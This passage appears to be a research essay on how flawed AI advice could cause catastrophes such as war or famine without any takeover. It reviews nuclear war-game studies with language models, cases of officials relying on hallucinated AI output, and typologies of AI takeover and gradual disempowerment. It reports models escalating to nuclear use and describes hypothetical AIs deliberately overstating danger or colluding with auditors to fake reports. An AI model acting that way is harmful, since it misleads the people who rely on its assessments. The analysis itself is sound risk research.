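The third stage can go wrong even if the AI describes every image correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state preparing to attack disperses its launchers 90% of the time, and a frightened state with no such plan does so 10% of the time. If the chance of an attack that day was 1% before the launchers moved, then afterwards it is

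(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%

An AI that reports a 90% chance of attack after launchers disperse has confused how often launchers disperse before an attack with how often an attack follows a dispersal. An official could find this error in minutes by asking how often launchers disperse in a crisis and no attack follows.

Armed forces already use AI in the early stages. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that most military decision-support systems are still in development, but some are in the field. One is the American Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets. With Maven, a unit of 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used it to get information to senior officers in minutes instead of hours or days. But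 a smaller staff also means fewer people who might notice a mistake.

These reports are about choosing targets in a war that has already begun. Kahn and colleagues describe Maven as a combination of computer vision, machine learning and data integration, not as a language model. Language models are entering defence work too, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. None of this establishes that a leader deciding whether to start a war has received a language model's assessment.

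Jensen and colleagues also note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers only the sixth stage, so a leader can fully control the decision and still base it on a wrong estimate from the third stage.

### How soldiers respond to wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use AI advice in a simple military task. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries partly obscured pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to say whether each one was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

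People who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, these figures include changes after both right and wrong advice, so the people who changed their answers least did not necessarily judge the advice best.

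Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%, apparently counting rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

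The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably too high. The researchers say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet the comparison includes 516 rounds, which is nearly every easy round with AI advice, since 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in 44% of rounds would have had about 519. The comparison therefore seems to count participants as rejecting advice when they kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

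Military accidents have involved both rejecting correct information from automated systems and relying too much on faulty ones. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the automated system that tells friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

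The West Point result is mildly reassuring about soldiers who can check advice visually, but the ministers in Case B have no guide to compare the launchers with. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and they were better at the task to begin with, though the statistical model adjusts for that. Kahn and colleagues add that an army may instruct its personnel, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual officers to be sceptical would not solve that problem.

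### War games with language models

Several researchers have put language models into simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 matches. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

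In 95% of the matches, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of those, the model had chosen a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every match against the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75% of its matches when there was one. Its median peak of escalation also rose with a deadline, from 175 to 900 on a scale that goes up to 1,000. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario it came with. If deadlines do have this effect, a government that tests a model without time pressure will learn little about the advice the model would give in Case B.

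The share of matches with nuclear weapons is not an estimate of what models would recommend in a real crisis, because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the match. A real leader also has to consider what will be left of the country. Payne says 21 matches are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and newer models have since replaced the ones he used.

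The models' predictions resemble advice more than their actions do. In one match, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. On the next turn, Gemini cited this record and forecast that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. A leader advised by Gemini would have received a wrong forecast supported by accurate observations. In another match, Claude noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 went further, to a strategic nuclear threat, and won. Claude's full assessment contained a useful warning, but a leader would miss it if staff passed on only the forecast.

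Jensen and colleagues asked models for recommendations, which is closer to Case B. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered many versions of each scenario, five times per version, by choosing from fixed options. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of answers. Both of these models are Chinese, and nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were to threaten rather than use the weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. A model can therefore look cautious on average even if its rare recommendations are the most dangerous.

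The recommendations were also unstable. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Staff who ask only once may rely on a recommendation that would have changed if they had asked again, and repeating the question is an easy way to find out. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different states may be strategically appropriate, and that they can't tell from their design whether it was.

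A model's advice can depend on the language of the request. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises a fictional nuclear power in a contest with a non-nuclear rival. After nine predetermined rounds of escalation, the model recommends an action for the tenth, and only the language varies. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Two allies that consulted the same model in their own languages might therefore receive opposite advice about the same crisis.

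Earlier models behaved erratically too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated two-week crisis in which all five models escalated, with no predictable pattern. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback. This is weak evidence that such training can reduce escalation, since it rests on one model.

In all of these simulations, the models chose or recommended actions with no human leader to read, question or reject them, so the results don't show how people would respond to such advice. The experiments with cadets and the public do include people, but their task was to identify aircraft. To measure how flawed advice affects leaders' decisions, researchers would have to give experienced officials a simulated crisis with either a sound or a flawed AI assessment and compare what they decide.

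### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

People have rejected false computer warnings of nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radar stations, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

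On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he doubted the new system. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

In 1979 the officers had a second, independent source of evidence. Petrov had less evidence, but the warning did not match how he expected a real attack to look. Both warnings were also about physical objects, so radar could soon confirm or refute them.

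The ministers in Case B lack these advantages. Their AI's claim is about the other side's intentions, which radar cannot detect. The AI has already combined the images, signals and troop movements, so there may be no separate source left to consult. It has probably also learned what experts expect an attack to look like, so its errors are less likely to look as odd as a five-missile attack. A government could get a partly independent check by giving the raw data to a second team of analysts who do not see the AI's conclusion.

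Two alarms that ended well are also weak evidence that people reliably catch such errors. Even if each alarm had a 50% chance of starting a war, both would end safely a quarter of the time. Payne raises a similar concern that the norm against using nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is, because no crisis between great powers with nuclear weapons has yet led to their use.

Still, ministers who believe the 90% estimate do not have to strike first. The major nuclear powers have submarines or other forces that could survive an attack, so a government that waits can still retaliate. A first strike also gains little if the opponent has such forces. Suppose it would reduce the country's own losses in a nuclear war by 5%. Striking then means suffering 95% of those losses for certain, while waiting means a 90% chance of suffering all of them. Even a government that cared only about its own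 losses should wait unless it was more than 95% sure of an attack. If no missiles come that day, it will know that the AI was wrong.

### Officials who relied on false information

In policy, the documented failures are far less serious. In England, West Midlands Police recommended banning supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. Its report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but the two clubs had never played each other, according to Gizmodo. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee found that West Ham had been playing the Greek club Olympiacos on the day in question.

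The source of the error took longer to find. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first insisted that the police did not use AI and blamed a Google search, according to PC Gamer. Weeks later, he told MPs that the false match had come from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot (Computing, *West Midlands police admit AI error*). He had learned this while the force was preparing its response to an official inquiry. Until then, anyone trying to prevent a repeat would have been trying to fix the wrong problem.

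Anybody could have checked the fixture in a minute, but nobody in the force did, perhaps partly because it supported what they already believed. Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports on the preliminary view of the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, which went back to people with first-hand knowledge, including the Dutch commanders who had policed a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. Microsoft told Gizmodo that it could not reproduce the error, so asking Copilot again might also have exposed it.

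The consulting firm Deloitte made a similar mistake in Australia. It used a language model while preparing a report for the federal employment department on a system of welfare penalties. The published report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the false references in 2025. Deloitte corrected the report and refunded part of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

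In both cases, outsiders noticed the error after officials had accepted the work. Some football supporters missed a match, and a government paid for a poor report. Neither decision could have killed millions of people, and both were easy to correct or avoid repeating.

These cases are also a biased sample of the errors that AI introduces into government. An invented football match or book is easy to expose, because a reader can look for it and find nothing. But an AI can overestimate how many farmers will plant a new crop without citing anything false. Nobody can infer from the known cases how many such errors remain undiscovered.

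A government could estimate how many errors a set of reports contains by having two teams audit it independently. Suppose the first team finds ten errors and the second finds eight, four of which the first team also found. The second team has then found four of the ten errors that the first team found, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the errors, its eight imply a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 14, so about six remain undetected. The true number will be higher if some errors are hard for both teams to see, as they would be if both used the same AI.

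Even without AI, policies based on bad information have killed millions of people. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported grain harvests much larger than the real ones. The state took grain from the countryside partly on the basis of those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. An AI could contribute to a similar disaster if it wrongly forecast good harvests and a ministry sold its grain reserve as a result. The error would become obvious only at harvest time, after the reserve was gone.

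But false reports were only one cause of the Chinese famine. Officials who knew the truth were afraid to say it, and the government persisted with its policy. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines do not occur in functioning democracies, because elections and a free press force governments to act in time. An AI's forecast would not remove that pressure, because people would complain about food prices whatever the AI had predicted, and the ministry could then start importing grain. The errors in Birmingham and Australia similarly came to light because MPs and an academic were free to question official claims.

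### When a risk estimate may itself be wrong

In Case C, the state bases a policy decision on an AI's technical estimate that the risk is one in a million, which is about a thousand times too low. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why such low estimates deserve suspicion. It was written with human scientists in mind, but its reasoning applies equally to AI.

A report that gives a very low risk is really giving the risk on the condition that its own argument is sound. Readers need the overall risk, which includes the possibility that the argument is flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

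P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the risk stated in the report, and P(X|not A) is the risk if the argument is unsound. Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is unsound at one in a thousand, and the risk in that case also at one in a thousand. The overall risk is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

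That is just over one in a million, or a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. With the same two assumptions, other reported risks change as follows:

| Risk in the report | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
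| Impossible | 1 in a million |

The correction hardly affects large risks. For small ones, it sets a minimum that no further calculation can lower. If an AI revises its estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the reader learns almost nothing new about safety. In Case C, if officials had thought there was a 1% chance that the AI's argument was unsound, and a one in a thousand risk of disaster if it was, they would have estimated the total risk at about 11 in a million, or 11 times the AI's figure. That is still too low, but it might have persuaded them to look at the argument again.

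*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In a talk, a physicist estimated the chance that it would create a destructive black hole at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that this estimate is wrong must be far larger.

The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), which is usually a guess. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a flaw in a safety report does not mean the project is dangerous. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use for the collider. They also consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Case C is different because a self-spreading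 insect has an obvious way of causing harm if the argument for its safety fails.

### Theories, models and calculations

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can be unsound. Its theory, such as a general account of how genes spread, may be wrong. Its model, which applies the theory to a particular case, may leave out something important. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation.

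AI will probably reduce mistakes in calculation, which are common. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. But better arithmetic would not have helped in Case C, where the AI multiplied correctly and the mistake was in the model.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 failed in a similar way. American scientists expected an explosion equivalent to four to eight million tonnes of TNT, but the bomb produced 15 million. The designers were leading experts who understood the relevant theory and knew that the stakes were high, but their model neglected the decay of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew.

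An AI trained on the physics of the time might have left it out too. If the AI had also written a clearer report than the scientists did and checked every calculation, readers might have trusted the prediction more, although the model behind it was no better.

Longer arguments have more places for errors. Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the analysis's argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

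The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to study the question if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held, but the experts who approved the experiment had relied on a faulty argument.

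### Ways to find the flaw before it matters

Among other remedies, Ord and colleagues recommend seeking separate arguments for the same conclusion. The safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three: such black holes would evaporate at once; if they did not, they would have to behave in ways that current physics makes unlikely; and any that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Three arguments written by the same AI would offer less protection, since they might share a mistake, just as the ten safety papers that relied on one theory might.

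Another remedy is to test the argument's predictions about smaller, more frequent failures. This could have prevented Case C. The AI's estimate implies that when one safeguard fails, the other still works 999 times out of 1,000. Engineers could breed the insects in cages until the first safeguard failed, which would take about 1,000 attempts on average, and then check whether the second had failed too. If it had, that would be strong evidence against the AI's model.

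The state might not need a new experiment. Someone must have measured the two failure rates, and the records of those tests may show whether the safeguards failed together, unless the engineers tested each safeguard in a separate strain of insect. An official could find out whether they did by asking how they obtained the figures, and would not need to be able to follow the AI's calculation.

Ord and colleagues also suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second tries to show that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticizing the other's work. In Case C, the second team would have a strong incentive to look for anything the two safeguards had in common. That team could include an AI, preferably one that had not seen the first team's model.

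All of this takes time and money, but very few technical projects need it. A dam, a reactor or a drug can do terrible harm if it fails, but that harm has limits, and engineers can learn from it. Regulators can therefore require years of independent testing for the rare project that spreads by itself or could affect a whole continent. Physicists have already shown that this is possible by writing and revising detailed safety analyses for their colliders, to rule out dangers that most of them considered imaginary.

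## Where typologies of AI catastrophe place this route

Somebody has to think of a danger before researchers can rule it out, as physicists did with dangers from their colliders. Researchers deciding what to worry about in AI often start from a typology, a classification of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Many well-known typologies cover only takeover, so they may undercount catastrophes caused by people acting on flawed advice.

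A typology can undercount this route by omitting an outcome, as a list of takeover scenarios omits the war in Case B, or by including an outcome but omitting its cause. If the successor in Case A seizes power, a list of takeovers will include that outcome, but perhaps not the flawed safety assessment that led the laboratory to release the successor.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers on AI policy have often divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as unethical use of AI, most clearly when the user is malicious, and accidents as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. They object that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm. For example, an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first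 blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a third category, structural risk, which covers pressures like these and how technology changes them. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one disputed account, its interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start the war even though the trains worked as intended. Similarly, AI that helps a state track its rival's missiles could push the rival to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI takes part in the fighting.

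A risk is structural, rather than an accident, if the danger would have been about the same even if a single person or system had behaved better. Case C is an accident, because one official could have prevented the famine by asking for the test records. Case A may be structural, because more careful researchers might only have delayed the catastrophe until a rival laboratory, under the same pressure, released a similar model. Case B is partly an accident and partly structural. A correct estimate would have prevented this war, but two nuclear powers with only hours to judge each other's intentions might start another by mistake.

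### Grouping risks by remedy

Shah and colleagues divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, based on the remedies each requires. They acknowledge that the groups overlap and don't cover everything. They count a case as a mistake only if a short sequence of the AI's outputs directly causes the harm.

The word "directly" is a problem for Cases B and C, because a human decision comes between the AI's output and the harm. On a strict reading, an honest error in either case belongs to none of the four groups. The user did not ask for harm, the AI did not knowingly cause any, and the error isn't structural because a better answer from one system would have prevented the harm. But Shah and colleagues count dangerous research and military AI among the possible sources of severe mistakes, so they probably intend a looser reading.

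They leave severe harm from mistakes out of their safety plan because they consider it much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They also leave out structural risks, because these often require new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't supply. So their classification can include flawed advice, but their plan addresses it only when the flaw comes from misalignment, as with sycophancy.

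### Sorting by who is accountable

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sort AI's harms to society by whose actions lead to them. They borrow the fault tree from safety engineering, in which the branches at each point cover every possibility, so that no failure can fall outside the tree. They admit that this guarantees little by itself. Sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, and would be useless. Their tree has six types:

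1. Nobody in particular is responsible for the harm.
2. The AI has a bigger impact than its creators expected.
3. The AI has a worse impact than its creators expected.
4. The creators don't care about the harm.
5. Criminals use the AI as a weapon.
6. States use the AI as a weapon.

Critch and Russell illustrate type 2 with a chatbot that helps people cope with stress. It does well in a six-month trial that does not include whole groups of friends. After its release, more than half of people in their twenties use it, and it often advises them to get some distance from what is stressing them. Friends who receive the same advice encourage each other to act on it, and many leave their jobs or colleges together.

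One example of type 3 is an AI mediator that helps governments negotiate treaties. It learns to increase the time people spend using it, so it settles small disputes in ways that satisfy the staff involved while making the agreements more and more complicated. The governments come to depend on it for foreign affairs. Trade declines, and wars become more frequent.

These two stories show that a typology from 2023 already included catastrophes from flawed advice. Neither story involves an AI seizing power or anyone using AI maliciously. Both are fictional, so they aren't evidence that such disasters are likely.

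Because types 2 and 3 depend on what the creators expected, the same error can belong to either. In Case C, the false assumption about the gene would be type 2 if the state used a general office assistant whose developer never imagined that it would affect a continent's food supply, but type 3 if the developer built the system to assess such projects. Case B is type 3, since anyone who builds an AI to warn of attacks expects it to influence decisions about war. Case A is also type 3, or type 4 if the laboratory's managers did not care whether the assessment was sound.

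### Typologies of takeover

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) defines takeover as AI systems with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions about the future. It compares seven published scenarios, mainly by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what misaligned goals the systems pursue. Case A fits this scheme, but none of these variables covers why people trusted the system enough to release it. A secondary variable, competitive pressure, comes closest.

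One of the scenarios, written by Christiano, does include flawed reports. In it, people train AI systems to make the world look good by human judgement. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly revenue that doesn't exist. People fix each problem as they find it and feel safer than they are, and later systems learn to control what people see. A reader who counts this scenario as a takeover, because of its outcome, may not notice how much of it consists of false reports.

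All seven scenarios involve AI systems that can make and carry out long-term plans. Clarke and Martin thought it implausible that systems without this ability could take control of the future. They left to later work the question of whether such systems could cause an existential catastrophe in some other way. Cases B and C raise this question.

Kenton, Shah and colleagues (2022) surveyed accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe in *Threat Model Literature Review* and, in a companion post, classified them by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. The technical cause in Case A would be whatever made the successor dangerous. A researcher's failure to notice a gap in an argument is not a technical cause, so it could appear only as part of the path. If the AI made an honest mistake in Case B or C, the case falls outside the review.

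### Catastrophe without a seizure of power

Other researchers have described catastrophes that don't begin with an AI seizing power. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that for the next few decades no single actor will dominate the world, change will be slow enough for people to follow, and no AI will have unlimited ambitions. He argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment, and that these will interact, making the total harm much greater than the sum of what each would cause alone. He also argues that the total may be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

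As an invented example of such an interaction, suppose a famine like the one in Case C would kill a million people by itself, and a cyberattack on ports would kill a thousand. If the attack stopped food imports during the famine, the two together might kill five million. Bales focuses mainly on harms that weaken a society's ability to deal with other harms. Unemployment can lead to unrest, repeated emergencies can exhaust governments, wealthy people may be too well protected to notice the damage, and disinformation can make it hard to agree on what is wrong. He sees three routes from a weakened society to existential catastrophe: a few people or states gain extreme power, society gradually hands most decisions to AI, or AI systems take over a world too weak to resist.

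Cases B and C fit Bales's category of accidents. He points out that accidents happen without AI, so AI makes matters worse only if it causes more harm than whatever it replaces. This could happen if AI makes more errors but is cheap enough that people use it anyway, or if it makes fewer errors but each does more damage, as when 100 countries ask the same AI adviser about a crop. Bales deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong and claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. His model therefore includes flawed advice but does not show how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

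*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI tries to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and close human oversight will lose to those that don't. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies can also use their new wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to stop.

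In a milder version, people remain wealthy but their share of economic influence shrinks. In a harsher one, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

The advice that drives gradual disempowerment need not be flawed. An AI may be right, for example, when it tells a company that it would earn more without human managers. *TASRA* includes a similar story in which software that recommends profitable decisions eventually runs almost every company, and the companies use up resources that people need to survive. Clarke and Martin count that story as a takeover.

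In Cases B and C, by contrast, people remain in charge but act on a false belief. Gradual disempowerment could still make such cases more likely. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. A state that no longer trains geneticists would have nobody to question the estimate in Case C.

### The three cases compared

Flawed advice also fits within two broader classifications. The International AI Safety Report 2026 divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It treats unreliable AI and loss of control as separate kinds of malfunction. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database compiled from many earlier classifications, sorts risks by subject and by cause. Its subjects include overreliance on AI. For causes, it records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after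 deployment.

Several of the placements below require judgement, because the classifications were not written with these cases in mind.

| Typology | Case A: a flawed safety assessment | Case B: a false warning of attack | Case C: an underestimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, largely structural | Accident, partly structural | Accident |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment of the successor; the assessment may be a mistake or misaligned | Mistake or misalignment | Mistake or misalignment |
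| *TASRA* | Type 3 or 4 | Type 3 | Type 2 or 3 |
| Clarke and Martin | Takeover | Absent | Absent |
| Kenton and colleagues | Misaligned AI | Absent if the error was honest | Absent if the error was honest |
| Bales | Takeover | Accident | Accident |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Not the process they describe | Absent | Absent |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Loss of control | Unreliable AI | Unreliable AI |
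| MIT AI Risk Repository | AI pursuing its own goals; overreliance | Overreliance | Overreliance |

The typologies that leave out Cases B and C cover narrower subjects, such as takeover or gradual disempowerment. The general typologies include both, though usually in a broad class that also contains car crashes and power cuts. Nearly all the typologies have a place for Case A, but most would classify the case by what the successor did rather than by why the laboratory released it.

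### The human decision and the AI's intent

In Cases B and C, people take the last step before the harm. Shah and colleagues count this as misuse only if the user intentionally instructs an AI to do harm, and the ministers in Case B just wanted to know whether an attack was coming. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader idea of unethical use might cover ministers who start a war without seeking a second opinion, though their fault would be negligence rather than malice.

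Researchers disagree about where negligence belongs. David Krueger, an AI researcher, criticised the usual division in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. As one commenter understood him, much of the existential risk may come from unintended events that result from negligence, which lie somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that, when people discuss a product, calling something an "accident" does not excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounds more like a claim that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

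The label could affect an inquiry, even though the dispute is partly about words. Investigators who call Case B an AI accident might repair the system without asking why the government had no rule requiring an independent assessment. If they call it a human decision to go to war, they might replace the ministers and keep the system.

Even when the facts are agreed, the label can also depend on how a typology treats the AI's intent. Suppose the system in Case B overstated the danger on purpose. Shah and colleagues would call this misalignment. Bales would call it an accident, because he counts harm from an AI's competent pursuit of undesirable goals as accidental when no human intended it. Critch and Russell would look at what the AI's creators intended.

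The AI's intent is a poor basis for grouping catastrophes. The ministers could not have told a deliberate exaggeration from an error, and either would have led to the same war. A second team of analysts with the raw data might have prevented it in both cases. Investigators may also never find out what the AI was trying to do, particularly if its data centre was destroyed. Intent is still worth recording, because sabotage and honest mistakes need different remedies.

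A typology would be more useful if it separately recorded each case's outcome, the flaw in the advice, the cause of that flaw, why people relied on the advice, and the pressures they were under. A case could then be classified even if the AI's intent was unknown. The MIT repository's causal scheme partly does this, but its single entry for who caused the harm fits Case B badly, because the harm required both the AI's error and the ministers' decision.

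### Whether takeover typologies undercount this route

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Takeover typologies include a catastrophe only if AI gains control.
2. Some catastrophes from flawed advice involve no such gain.
3. These catastrophes are likely enough to matter.
4. Leaving them out misdirects effort.

Premise 1 is true by definition, which limits its force. A list of takeover scenarios isn't meant to cover all catastrophes, and Clarke and Martin state that theirs doesn't capture every risk from advanced AI. Readers who want a broader classification can use one that includes accidents and structural risks.

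The premise matters only if people treat takeover as nearly the whole danger. Some evidence suggests that takeover dominates discussion. Clarke (2022), in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, calls misaligned, power-seeking AI the most discussed source of existential risk from AI. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think current discussion mostly concerns deliberate misuse and sudden action by misaligned systems. These are researchers' impressions, not counts of papers or budgets, and people can discuss one danger most without believing it is the only one.

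Cases B and C support premise 2, but they might not belong in a typology of existential risk. A war or famine that kills millions would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, yet humanity could recover from it. A nuclear war might prevent recovery, but a failed harvest on one continent almost certainly would not.

One reply is that a smaller disaster can make an existential one more likely. A famine, for example, might weaken governments that would otherwise have regulated AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should include AI systems less powerful than people, including those that existed at the time. A comment on Clarke and Martin's post lists AI advisers misleading politicians as one possible small disaster. Such disasters could warn people of the danger, or damage institutions and leave society more vulnerable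 to takeover.

This reply weakens the argument. If a famine matters because it makes takeover more likely, then the existential catastrophe is still a takeover, so a takeover typology includes the outcome and omits only one of its causes.

Premise 3 has the least evidence. Officials have acted on false information from AI, but the known results are a football ban and a poor report on welfare. The simulated crises involved no human leaders. Shah and colleagues' estimate for mistakes is low partly because "severe harm" is a high bar, and it doesn't cover advice that training has made misleading. How likely flawed advice is to cause a catastrophe without an AI takeover is therefore very uncertain, and a low estimate would be as hard to defend as a high one.

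Premise 4 does not follow from the other three. Some work protects against several dangers. If a laboratory learns to find hidden assumptions in AI-written safety research, a government can probably use the same methods on the risk estimate in Case C. But many defences against takeover, such as containing the AI more securely or testing it for scheming, would not have saved the harvests. The state needed someone to ask whether the two safeguards had ever failed together.

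To show that effort is misdirected, critics would have to compare what an extra year of work achieves in each area. A typology with no entry for Case C does no harm if crop regulators are already working on the problem. Critch and Russell think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. A separate entry for flawed advice meets that standard if it leads governments to adopt checks they would not have adopted to prevent accidents in general.

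### Counting the same catastrophe twice

An advocate of the argument could also overcount. Suppose that AI contributes to a catastrophe in each of 100 imagined futures, divided as follows:

| | AI takes over | No takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed advice contributed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Flawed advice played no part | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In an invented example, 50 of 100 catastrophic futures involve takeover, 40 involve flawed advice, and 30 involve both. A takeover typology misses the outcome in the ten futures with flawed advice but no takeover. In the 30 with both, it includes the outcome but may miss the cause. Only 60 of the 100 futures involve takeover or flawed advice. A report that attributes 50% of catastrophes to takeover and 40% to flawed advice might seem to explain 90% of them, because it counts the 30 futures with both twice.

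Classifying each catastrophe once by outcome and once by cause avoids this, as long as shares from one classification are never added to shares from the other. Better advice would not prevent all of the 40%, because in some of those futures a laboratory in a race might have released the successor even after an honest assessment.

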